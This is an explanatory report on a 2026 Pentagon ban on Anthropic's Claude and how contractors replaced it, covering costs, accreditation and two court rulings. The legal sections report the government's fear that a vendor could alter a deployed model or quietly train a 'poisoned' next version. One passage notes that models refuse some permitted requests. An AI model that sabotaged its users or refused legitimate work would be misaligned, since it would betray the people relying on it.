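A hypothetical company with 12 employees writes software that finds faults in electronics. It sells the software to a maker of signal processors, which supplies a prime contractor building an experimental radar for the Air Force Research Laboratory. It also sells a version to airlines. The company finds five uses of Claude.

| Use | Decision | What the company does |
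| --- | --- | --- |
| The radar version sends fault records to Claude through Bedrock and displays a summary | Remove | Reports the use at once and takes the feature out by 1 September |
| Engineers write code for both versions with Claude Code | Separate | Stops using it on the radar version and keeps it for the airlines |
| The radar team uses a project management tool whose vendor will not say which model runs its assistant | Report | Turns off the assistant and discloses that the vendor has not answered |
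| Claude wrote scripts in 2025 that test the radar version | Keep | Reviews the scripts and discloses their origin |
| The sales manager uses Claude to write advertisements for the airline version | Keep | Leaves it out of the certificate, which covers only the radar contract |

Only the fault summary is simple to classify, though the company may need another model to replace it. A second Claude account isn't enough to separate the engineers' work, because the two versions share code. An engineer might fix a bug with Claude in the airline version and then copy the fix into the radar version. The company would have to keep new Claude-written code out of the shared parts or stop using Claude on both versions. With only a few engineers, it may find the second option cheaper.

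The company does not know whether its project management tool uses Claude. If the vendor still has not answered by late August, the cautious course is to move the radar project to another tool. The old test scripts carry some legal risk, but rewriting them would take time and could introduce errors just as the engineers are replacing the fault summary. Disclosing the scripts gives the processor maker a chance to object before the company signs anything final.

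The company also has very little time. If the prime receives the laboratory's notice on 9 July, and the prime and the processor maker each take a week to pass it on, the company hears on Thursday 23 July. If each of them also wants three days to compile its suppliers' answers, the company must reply by Sunday 26 July. That leaves one full working day for an inventory that the laboratory had allowed 23 days to complete.

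In that time the company could report the fault summary and the coding assistant, which its engineers know about, and list the questions still unanswered. If the form asks for a plan for full removal, the company would have to define full removal as removal from the radar contract. Otherwise it would be promising to give up Claude in its airline business too.

### The burden on small firms

McCarter & English thought the ban would hurt thousands of small and midsize subcontractors that had no budget for the change. The firm's most specific concern was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's program for checking how contractors protect sensitive information. Level 2, the program's middle tier, requires a company to document its security in detail, and the firm wrote that AI tools had made this affordable for many small companies. It warned that losing the tools could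 make certification "economically unviable" for some of them.

That seems too strong as a general claim, because other models can also draft security documents. A company would have a more serious problem if its compliance product was built on Claude and the vendor could not change models quickly. McCarter & English gave no figures and named no company that had lost its certification or given up seeking it.

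ACT told the appeals court that small firms lacked the legal departments to interpret unclear orders and the money to replace their code or AI agents whenever a vendor fell out of favor. It expected many to run separate lines of work with different models to keep Claude out of products for certain customers. Meyer similarly said his friend's company would have to build and check a separate process for one customer, at a price agreed before anyone had foreseen the extra work. ACT was asking the court to block the ban, and its examples are composites without names or costs. They plausibly describe how small software firms work, but they don't show how many firms were affected or how much they spent.

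ACT also conceded that a small developer on a Pentagon contract could plausibly stop its own use of Claude. Its stronger complaint was that the developer could not know whether other people had used Claude to write the tools it relied on. The burden on a small firm therefore depended heavily on what its customer asked. Answering only for its own use on one contract might take a firm a few days. If a prime contractor wanted a guarantee about every vendor and every open-source package, the firm could spend months searching and still be unable to sign truthfully.

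Some small firms may have found it easier to drop Claude everywhere. Lee and colleagues recommended answering contract by contract rather than for the whole enterprise, which protects a company's commercial use of Claude. But later in September, after the appeals court upheld the Section 4713 designation, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic products entirely. A large company can afford separate teams, accounts and code for its defense work. For the 12-person company, supervising the use of Claude on the airline version might take more work than Claude saved in programming.

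## March to October 2026: replacing Claude with other vendors' models

A contractor that removed Claude from a Pentagon product usually had to replace it with another model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quoted a source close to Palantir who called it "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." About two weeks later, Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026). Both could be right, because the first was talking about installing a model on a server and Saunders about getting security approval for a whole system. Between those two steps, contractors also had to rewrite the software around the model, test it and retrain users.

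### The software around the model

The hypothetical 12-person company sends radar fault records to Claude through Amazon Bedrock and displays a summary. If it switches to an OpenAI model, its engineers start with the interface, the format for requests and replies. Each model maker arranges the instructions, text and settings a little differently. Bedrock also has a common format that works with most of its models. If the engineers used it from the start, this step may take an afternoon. If they used Anthropic's own format, they have to rewrite every part of the program that sends requests to the model or reads its replies.

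Tool calls are harder to move to a new model. For example, the program might let the model look up a part's repair history. The model cannot open the database, so it returns the name of a function and a part number. The program runs the function and sends back the result, which the model uses to write its summary. Anthropic's interface returns the part number as structured data, while OpenAI's usually returns it as a string that the program has to decode. An engineer can fix that in a day, but it takes longer to discover that the new model looks up the same part three times, or skips the lookup and makes up a history. MCP, the open protocol that Anthropic created, can save work on connecting the model to the database, but it does not make two models use the database the same way.

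The prompts, which are the written instructions the program sends with every request, tend to fill up with corrections for one model's habits. An engineer may have added "do not speculate about causes" because Claude's summaries kept guessing at them. Another model might follow that instruction so literally that it leaves out a cause the technician had recorded. Few teams write down why they added each line, so the engineers may have to remove the lines one at a time and see what goes wrong.

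### Tests against a baseline

To know whether the new model is good enough, the company needs a record of how well Claude did the job. It could take 400 old fault records whose causes it knows, run them through both models and count the mistakes. If Claude gets 20 wrong and the new model gets 16 wrong, the new model is better overall. But if Claude got 12 of those 16 right, the technicians will have to look for errors that Claude didn't make.

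The engineers should also run each record several times, because a single run can't show whether the model's answers vary. One IT contractor complained to Reuters that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

A contractor of the Air Force Research Laboratory had to collect Claude's answers on radar records before 1 September, because running Claude after the removal date, even just for comparison, would arguably count as using it on the contract. Without those answers, the contractor could measure the new model's error rate but could not prove to its customer that the product was no worse than before.

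### Approval on each network

A new model needs approval on the network where it will run, and the product containing it usually needs another review. The Pentagon's secret and top secret networks are separate from the internet and from each other, so someone has to install a copy of the model on each one. Approval for controlled unclassified information does not cover secret data. A company that sells the same product at both levels can reuse much of its paperwork, but the product has to pass two reviews.

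Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. Saunders's figure of 12 to 18 months applied to a new system replacing an existing one. Officials can review a change to part of an approved system more quickly, so a company had a strong reason to present its new model as that kind of change. Whether the approving official would agree probably depended on how much of the surrounding software had also changed.

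A small integrator also cannot finish its review until the cloud provider has the new model approved and running on the right network. In early March no rival model was running on the classified networks, so even a company that had finished its rewriting and testing could not have moved its classified product to one.

### People who had learned Claude's mistakes

Users learn through trial and error which of a model's answers to double-check. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), worried that the risk would rise slightly early in the switch, because people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The switch would be hardest on users who had built the most elaborate automated workflows around Claude.

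In March, according to Air Force Times, some Pentagon staff had gone back to using Microsoft Excel to do by hand the data searches that Claude had done. Developers were frustrated because switching to another vendor's agents meant losing the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Integrators needed these Pentagon users to test the replacements, and a user who expects Claude to come back has little reason to spend a week testing them.

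Contractors could move quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or remove Claude in a way that let them restore it if the Pentagon reversed the order. Keeping the old prompts and a small adapter for Anthropic's interface takes very little work, and a company with commercial customers may need both anyway. But a company that keeps them has to test every new feature on two models.

### Products designed for several models

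Palantir had said for at least a year that its software did not depend on a single model. In April 2025 its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, described an approach called "K LLM", which meant running several models instead of relying on one. According to TBPN Digest (2025), a site that summarizes a technology talk show, he pointed out that makers retire their models and had already retired the original GPT-4. Palantir's tools were supposed to let customers compare models side by side and switch safely between them.

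In a product designed to let engineers swap models, only one layer contains code for a particular model, and the rest of the software calls that layer. The team keeps test questions for each task and runs them on every model it might use. To replace Claude, the engineers change the layer, run the tests and adjust the prompts that fail. In a product built around Claude, the prompts, tool calls and error handling are scattered through the program, and the engineers first have to find them all.

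Even a well-designed product needs a second model to switch to, and there was none on the classified networks. Customers can also tie a flexible platform to one model through the workflows they build on it. Both problems seem to have occurred with Maven.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI program, combines data from many sources to help analysts identify military points of interest and choose targets more quickly. Palantir builds the software, the Maven Smart System, and had included Claude in it since 2024, according to Futurism's *Killer Claude*. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in mid-March that the company was "still in the middle of all this," Mathews (2026) reported in Fortune.

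On 4 March, Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. One of their two sources said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Palantir therefore depended on Claude both as the model Maven called while running and, through Claude Code, as a tool that had helped write some of the surrounding prompts and workflows. These workflows can in principle run on another model, but someone has to check each one.

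Claude's own role in Maven is less clear. Washington Post sources described a system that produced precise coordinates for missile strikes and ranked the targets by importance. Kahn said that on classified networks Claude sat on top of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an agent, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. These accounts can both be true if Claude summarized intelligence while other parts of Maven located the targets. Which task Claude did matters for its replacement, because analysts can tolerate clumsier summaries for a few weeks but not wrong coordinates.

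The United States was at war with Iran, and the military planned to keep using Claude in Maven until a replacement was ready, two sources told the Washington Post, as McNamee noted in Capital Brief. Going back to manual work would have taken far more staff time. Sankar later said that planning 1,000 strikes in a single day had once taken 50 people two weeks, and that one person could now do it in four hours. He was speaking as a seller and about AI in general, but even a much smaller saving would explain why commanders did not want a gap between Claude and its replacement.

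While other parts of the military waited, a Marine colonel quoted in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. Palantir may therefore have had to support Maven both with and without Claude at the same time, for different users.

Palantir probably replaced Claude in Maven between mid-April and July, within about five months of the ban. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", which should mean July at the latest (Vincent, *DOD poised to move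 all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

Sankar said on television on 11 October that Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Michael and Sankar both had reasons to describe the change as smooth, since Michael had pushed for it and Sankar's company had carried it out. Sankar's claim is still plausible for Maven, because the military could keep using Claude until the new models worked. Other contractors cannot learn from it how many hours Palantir's engineers spent on the job.

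Palantir was also unusually well placed because it already had an accredited environment for secret data and the Pentagon badly needed its product. A subcontractor with a small tool on the same network could not expect officials to review its new model as quickly.

### Which models became available, and where

Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on the Pentagon's unclassified systems before the ban, and that their makers had lifted some of their usual safeguards for that use. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the ban. In March, heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* noted that government agencies could now also buy OpenAI's services through Amazon's cloud. Companies that already reached Claude through Amazon might therefore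 be able to keep Amazon as their supplier.

The Pentagon added Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash to its AI portal on 27 April (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). On 1 May it signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, among them. The agreements allowed the companies to bring in their models, but the models still had to pass security reviews.

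| When | Where | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Unclassified systems | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok |
| February | Classified networks | Claude only |
| 27 April | The Pentagon's AI portal | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash added |
| 1 May | Classified networks | Agreements with seven companies |
| By September | Maven | Newer versions of ChatGPT, and Grok |
| October | Pentagon systems in general | OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, plus open-weight ones including Nemotron, made by Nvidia |

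Sankar gave the October list and said that users who build applications choose the model themselves. An open-weight model is one that others can download and run on their own machines. Its maker cannot change or withdraw an installed copy, so an integrator that uses one depends less on the maker but has to do more of the hosting and testing itself.

### How users compared them with Claude

In February, an official conceded that the other companies were "just behind" Anthropic in specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The IT contractor who complained about Grok in March called Claude "the best."

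The Pentagon started its own comparison at the beginning of March, three days after Hegseth's post. It asked 25 "power users" which of the rival models they preferred, according to a Bloomberg story that The Star published as *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). The preferences of 25 experienced users can't show whether a model would work in all the programs that contractors had built on Claude. A model that users like chatting with may still fail when a program needs its answer in a strict format.

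By September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them." He was relaying other people's opinions about a change he had championed. The comparison was probably also uneven, because models on a classified network don't change until someone installs a new version, and the Pentagon had little reason to install newer versions of Claude after February. Maven's users may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. Michael's account is therefore weak evidence about which company makes the better model, but it suggests that the new product worked better than the one it replaced, which is mostly what an integrator needs to know.

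Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the Pentagon's portal, GenAI.mil, which had no programming interface and did not let the official build agents. The complaint is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the models. Because a program needs a programming interface to call a model, contractors also could not substitute GenAI.mil for Bedrock in their own products.

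### Choosing a supplier under "any lawful use" terms

The Pentagon wanted the right to use AI for any lawful purpose, a demand Anthropic had partly refused. An integrator that accepts this demand has to check the cloud provider's terms as well as the model maker's license.

According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand, then hastily added limits on surveillance to its terms after a backlash from its staff and the public. The Pentagon evidently still accepted OpenAI as a supplier. But an integrator that had relied on the original terms to promise any lawful use would have had to check its contract against the new ones.

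The terms a vendor negotiates with the Pentagon also may not apply to a contractor that buys the same model through an ordinary cloud account. The contractor could then face a stricter usage policy than its customer does. It can ask the vendor for the government terms, or write into its own contract that the customer's rights go no further than the model's license. A large prime contractor can probably get the government terms. A small subcontractor may get neither, because the prime will want to pass down the Pentagon's clause unchanged.

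A model may refuse requests that its license permits, because makers train models to decline some requests. For example, it might refuse to summarize a report about explosives. Integrators therefore have to include such requests in their tests. A company that chose a supplier only by its license could deliver a product that doesn't do part of its job.

### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasts from February and March differed widely because they covered different things. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported in late February that the military might need three months or longer to have a comparably powerful tool on its classified networks again.

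| Who | What they were talking about | Estimate or result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense One's sources, February | Regaining a comparable tool on classified networks | Three months or longer |
| Scientific American, March | Installing a different model | Minutes |
| Stanley, 17 March | Starting to replace the products used in the Iran operations | More than a month |
| Saunders, March | Certifying a new system in place of an existing one | 12 to 18 months |
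| Michael, 10 September | Classified work already moved | About 90 percent |
| Sankar, 11 October | Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon | Replaced |

The February forecast was the most accurate. The Pentagon signed its agreements with the seven companies two months after the ban, and Maven had moved off Claude within about five months.

Saunders's estimate looks too long for the Pentagon's main classified systems. Michael said that 90 percent of the work had moved within 188 days of the March removal memo, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of September. But the Pentagon had advantages that an ordinary contractor lacks. Its own officials grant the approvals, so it could put its most important systems first. Integrators could also add new models to already approved systems, which is a smaller job than the one Saunders described.

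Michael did not explain what he was counting. If he meant users or the volume of work, a few large platforms such as Maven could account for most of the 90 percent, and the other 10 percent could include many small systems that are slow to change. His figure also covered only classified work, so it left out unclassified products and the coding assistants in contractors' offices, which is where many of the smaller companies used Claude.

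### Who paid for the change

A contractor on a cost-reimbursement contract, a type common in research, can charge the Pentagon for the hours its engineers spend replacing Claude, as long as the costs are reasonable and belong to that contract. But it usually has to stay within the contract's cost ceiling, so the money may come out of other work on the same program. The contractor may earn no extra fee for those hours.

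On a fixed-price contract, the contractor pays for the change first and then asks for an adjustment. The standard clause gives a company 30 days from receiving a written change order to claim more money or time, although the contracting officer can accept a later request. A small company could easily miss that deadline while it was still searching its systems for Claude.

The hypothetical 12-person company might put two engineers on the new fault summary for six weeks. At 40 hours a week each and $150 an hour, their 480 hours would cost $72,000. If the new model is $2,000 cheaper to run over the rest of the contract, the fair adjustment is $70,000 plus a reasonable profit. But if the engineers spend a third of those hours on improvements that also go into the airline version, the customer can refuse to pay for that third.

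The company also has no contract with the Pentagon. It has to claim its costs from the maker of signal processors, which has to claim from the prime contractor, which has to claim from the government. If the prime never received a formal change, or decides that a claim would annoy its customer, the small company may have to pay for everything itself.

Contractors generally absorbed the cost in several other situations:

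- A company that dropped Claude in early March, when it had only Hegseth's post to go on, can hardly claim that its contracting officer ordered the change.
- A vendor that sells the same subscription to many customers usually cannot bill one of them for changing the product. It can raise its price at renewal.
- A bidder for a new contract that forbids Claude has to include the cost in its price, or accept a smaller profit.

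A company usually treats tools that its whole staff use, such as coding assistants, as overhead and spreads the cost over all its contracts. The Pentagon then pays part of that cost through the cost-reimbursement contracts. On fixed-price contracts, the company recovers nothing until it prices the next one.

Saunders told Reuters that replacing the models was "a substantial cost" and also a loss of productivity, but did not give a sum. The $1 billion that Jeans and Stone mentioned is the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other national security agencies, not an estimate of what the change cost. Lost productivity is the hardest part of the cost to recover, because a company would have to prove how much slower its engineers worked without Claude than with it.

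### Continued use and exemptions

An exemption from Davies required having no viable alternative, and the National Security Agency (NSA) could argue that it had none to Anthropic's model Mythos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that senior NSA officials said it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems without Mythos. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks.

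The newspaper reported in August that the NSA was still allowed to use Anthropic's products despite the ban. Nobody needed an exemption before 29 September, so the report does not prove that Davies had granted one. The NSA might have had a separate arrangement, or it might have been using the time everyone had before that date. But if the NSA kept Mythos into October, Sankar's statement that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI was too broad, and he was probably thinking of Maven and similar systems.

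Most contractors would find it hard to argue, as NSA officials did, that no other model could do the job as well. A company that used Claude to summarize fault records, for example, could choose among several models by the summer. It needed more time to finish its tests and reviews, and asking its customer to move the delivery date was probably a more realistic way to get that time than asking Davies to let it keep Claude.

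The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters of a plan to slow the phase-out in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle within six months. A contractor that waited for the same reason would have reached September with no settlement and very little time to build a replacement.

### The case against relying on one vendor

Michael argued that the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic was dangerous regardless of the quarrel. In March he described the "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how indispensable the company had become and what losing access would mean (Ma 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). In September he said the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model." He asked what would have happened if that model had been Gemini, or another that had failed to keep up with the best.

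This is a good argument for having several suppliers. The leading model changes often, makers retire old versions, and a military that can use only one company's product has little bargaining power. The trouble contractors had replacing Claude supports Michael's point, since most of it would have been less severe if a second model had already been running on the classified networks.

Reducing dependence on a single supplier is a weaker argument for banning Anthropic. The Pentagon could have added OpenAI, Google and xAI and kept Claude as a fourth choice, which would have reduced its dependence even more. The ban also made companies do in six months what they could have done more cheaply at their next major update. Michael would presumably answer that a supplier with its own limits on military use is a risk even as one of four. But that objection is to Anthropic's terms, and would apply to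 any supplier that added similar limits later, as OpenAI did in March.

Using models from several vendors means more work for integrators, even when nothing goes wrong. Each model needs its own tests and its own approval on each network, and someone has to repeat the tests whenever a vendor releases a new version. A large company can sell that work to customers. Sankar said in late October that Palantir had put a lot of work into helping customers change models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic*). He had earlier credited the ability to switch models with driving the company's commercial growth. Palantir still works with Anthropic. The 12-person company might reasonably keep one spare model tested and ready, and leave the rest until a customer offers to pay for it.

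## August to December 2026: two court rulings and what contractors now owe

Two courts ruled on whether the Pentagon could ban Claude while contractors were still replacing it, and they reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation. When Davies's deadline arrived on 29 September, the ban still applied to Pentagon work, but contractors could use Claude for other customers.

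### The California judgment

Lin decided the case without a trial because nobody disputed the key facts. The government's only explanation for the designation was Michael's four-page memo of 2 March. By August, its lawyers had dropped his main argument, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and were arguing instead that a future version might arrive already "poisoned."

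The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Section 3252 concerns "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms." Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, so they could not be sabotage. The government replied that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage later. Lin found no evidence for that inference. One Anthropic employee had questioned one use of Claude but had taken no further action. She added that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could hide something harmful in an update. If that possibility and a lack of trust were enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate any supplier it found difficult.

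Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules required. He wrote that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. He did not discuss any in his six identical notices to congressional committees. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating Anthropic's contract at the time.

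The government argued that less intrusive measures were not enough because its ordinary purchasing powers could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo, and that the ordinary rules already had ways to keep out a risky subcontractor.

Lin also concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result on X. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, an odd message to send to a company suspected of sabotage. In Lin's view, the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied the company due process by giving it no chance to respond first.

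The government argued that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without recording a supply chain concern. The government has a partial answer, since a customer can accept a restriction until it wants to do what the restriction forbids. But that is a reason to change suppliers, which Lin had never stopped the Pentagon from doing.

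The ban on "any commercial activity" was easier to decide because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. At the July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a government lawyer said the Secretary had no authority beyond the purchasing actions listed in the law (Parloff, 2026). The government still asked Lin not to treat the ban as a final order, but she refused because Hegseth had issued it in unqualified terms. A contractor that kept a commercial Claude account in early March had therefore disobeyed a final order, even though the order was unlawful.

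### What the relief order forbids and permits

Lin set out the remedies in a separate order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she:

- set aside the Section 3252 designation and sent it back to the Pentagon
- set aside the ban on commercial activity with Anthropic
- set aside other agencies' actions to carry out Trump's directive
- barred the government from enforcing or giving effect to the directives

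The judge refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. She wrote that the government had already complied with her temporary injunction for five months and had not identified any harm from it.

Because Lin sent the designation back, Hegseth can reconsider it. He could complete the missing steps fairly easily, but he would also need new evidence, since Lin found that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the definition.

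The Pentagon may still choose another vendor, as it could under the March injunction, so a program office can ask for a product without Claude. The contractor can ask the office to put that request in the form of a contract change with a price.

Lin's ruling also affects Davies's first removal memo, issued in March. Lin held that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, had unlawfully ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products. To identify the Pentagon's order, she cited the part of her ruling that describes the March memo, and she did not discuss the April memo that replaced it. A contractor whose letter cited only the March memo or Section 3252 so had good reason to ask for another legal basis. If the office then cited the April memo and Section 4713, Lin's ruling was little help to the contractor.

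For civilian work, Lin found that five agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services, had taken only interim steps, so they won on one of Anthropic's claims. But the department still lost on the free speech and due process claims. The FDA is part of that department, so it cannot make the hypothetical company with an FDA contract drop Claude because of Trump's directive, though it can still prefer another model for its own reasons.

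### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the Washington case, Anthropic told the court in June that it had received the government's decision on its request for reconsideration. It then filed a second petition, apparently against that decision, and the judges combined the two. On 25 September they denied both by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, for himself and Judge Rao.

Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 supply chain law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In his view, weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) explains that the majority also accepted the urgent national security grounds for excluding Anthropic immediately, so Hegseth could skip the 30 days a supplier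 usually has to respond.

Section 4713 covers the risk that a person will "manipulate" a product, and Anthropic had argued that this meant hidden acts by someone hostile to the United States. The majority's result requires a broader reading, in which an American company that disagrees with its customer can be a supply chain risk if it might quietly train its next model to follow the company's own policies. The majority found the Pentagon's fear of this reasonable, which is much easier to show than that the company planned to do it.

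It also makes Anthropic's best technical argument less useful. The company cannot alter a model already running on a Pentagon network, but it trains every new version, so its lack of access does not rule out a problem in the next one. Anthropic replies that the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each version and can refuse to install it. Katsas and Rao seemed unconvinced by this kind of reassurance at the argument in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas as worrying that the model was "still unpredictable", while Rao called it "a fundamental black box."

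The majority left the whole designation in place, which also let the Pentagon break completely with Anthropic without reviewing each prime contractor's products to decide where Claude was dangerous. This made the ban simpler to run, but a contractor could not avoid it by proving its own use harmless. A company that used Claude to edit the wording of maintenance manuals was in much the same position as one that used it to summarize intelligence.

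#### The dissent

Judge Henderson dissented in September, concluding that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. She had objected strongly to Hegseth's decision at the argument. (The Clearinghouse's summary says she concluded that Anthropic did meet the definition, but a "not" must be missing, since that would have been a reason to join the majority.) If she is right, Section 4713 cannot support the exclusion, no matter how much the Pentagon distrusts the company.

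The wording of the law supports her conclusion. Judges often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the words before it. Here "manipulate" follows sabotage and the malicious addition of unwanted functions, so it probably means something similarly underhanded. Anthropic, by contrast, had told the Pentagon exactly which uses it would not allow. The majority's best reply is that Congress was concerned with risk, so an agency does not have to wait for a supplier to do something underhanded.

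This disagreement also matters to contractors that have already replaced Claude. Every large language model is a black box to its buyers. If opacity and a loss of trust are enough for a designation, the Pentagon could exclude OpenAI, Google or xAI after a dispute, and contractors that had switched to the excluded company's model would have to pay for a second replacement. The government would presumably say that Anthropic gave it particular reasons for distrust, but OpenAI's limits on surveillance could lead to a similar dispute.

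### Why both rulings can stand

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) treated Hegseth's two designations as separate decisions, and challenges to them went to different courts. Lin had no power to cancel the Section 4713 designation, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing her judgment on Section 3252. Each court could therefore grant the winning side everything it had asked for without contradicting the other court's order.

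The courts' reasons are harder to reconcile. Some of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes. But Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, while the D.C. Circuit found neither, on largely the same events. The courts differed mainly in how much evidence they wanted before deferring to the Pentagon. Lin wanted a specific reason to suspect sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit majority left more of that judgment to the Secretary.

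On due process, Lin relied on an 18 August decision by the D.C. Circuit. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a technology firm, as a Chinese military company. The court held that Hesai should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, because the government had not shown a particular need for haste. Five weeks later, the same court ruled for the government against Anthropic, partly on different reasoning about urgency.

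### What a contractor may and must do

Neither court ordered a contractor to do anything. Lin's order restrains the government, and the D.C. Circuit only refused to cancel a designation. A company's duty still comes from its contract, a valid direction from its contracting officer, or a promise to another company. The position after both rulings is roughly this:

| Work | What a contractor may do | What it must do | Source of the duty |
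| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon product with Claude inside | Keep Claude only under an exemption | Remove Claude as its contract or contracting officer directs, and answer certificates truthfully | The contract, backed by the Section 4713 designation |
| Coding assistants and other tools for Pentagon work | Ask for another legal basis if a demand cites only Section 3252 | Stop using Claude where the contract or a valid direction forbids it | The contract; the government also interprets Section 4713 this way |
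| Work for other federal agencies | Use Claude if the agency accepts it | Follow that agency's contract and security rules | That agency's contract |
| Commercial work | Use Claude and buy it directly from Anthropic | Keep any promises made to prime contractors or customers | Private contracts |

The second row is still the least certain. The Justice Department assured Lin in March that contractors could write Pentagon software with Claude under a general license, but that assurance covered only Section 3252. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation without settling every later dispute about what it requires of a particular company. A company that wants to rely on the narrow reading should get its contracting officer's written agreement before its engineers use Claude again.

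Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* recorded that the Justice Department accepted in the same case that contractors could use Claude for other federal work. But if a contractor sells the same program to the Army and the FDA, it has to maintain two versions to keep Claude in the FDA's copy. It may decide that this is not worth the trouble and remove Claude from both, even though no court or agency requires it to.

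Neither designation covers commercial work, but a prime contractor can still ask for stricter limits than the government does. Suppose the hypothetical 12-person company has promised its customer, the maker of signal processors, that nobody in the business will use Anthropic's products. Lin's order binds the government and does not cancel that promise. If an engineer uses Claude Code on the airline version, the company has broken a private contract. To allow that use, it would have to negotiate a narrower promise. It has a good argument for one after the August judgment, because the customer can no longer say that the Pentagon requires the wider promise.

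### After the 29 September deadline

The timing of the rulings could easily have misled contractors. When Lin ruled on Thursday 27 August, the Air Force Research Laboratory's contractors had five days left to remove Claude. A manager who read that a judge had struck down the designation might have stopped the work, even though the Section 4713 designation was still in force. The D.C. Circuit then ruled on a Friday, and Davies's deadline was the following Tuesday, so a company that had waited for the court had two working days to replace its model.

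A company that missed the date without an exemption could not truthfully certify full compliance. It could report that Claude was still in the product, give a removal date and ask for more time, but it might lose the contract by doing so. The duty to comply also continues after a company truthfully certifies compliance. If the contract forbids Claude and an engineer starts using it again in November, the company's next invoice could be a false claim.

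Enforcement is hard to see from outside. The Clearinghouse's two case histories mention no penalty against a contractor, but they follow Anthropic's lawsuits and would not necessarily include one. When a whistleblower sues under the False Claims Act, the complaint stays secret for at least 60 days, and judges often extend that period while the government investigates. A suit filed on 30 September would have stayed secret until at least 29 November. An official can also decline to renew a contract, and the company may never learn whether Claude was the reason.

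#### Clauses in new contracts

A bidder generally has to object to a clause against Anthropic's products before bids are due rather than after the award. A clause that forbids using the products "in performing this contract" does not restrict the rest of the bidder's business, but one that forbids "any use" by the bidder would restore much of the commercial ban that Lin set aside. The bidder could cite her order when asking the contracting officer to narrow such a clause.

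#### Disputes over cost

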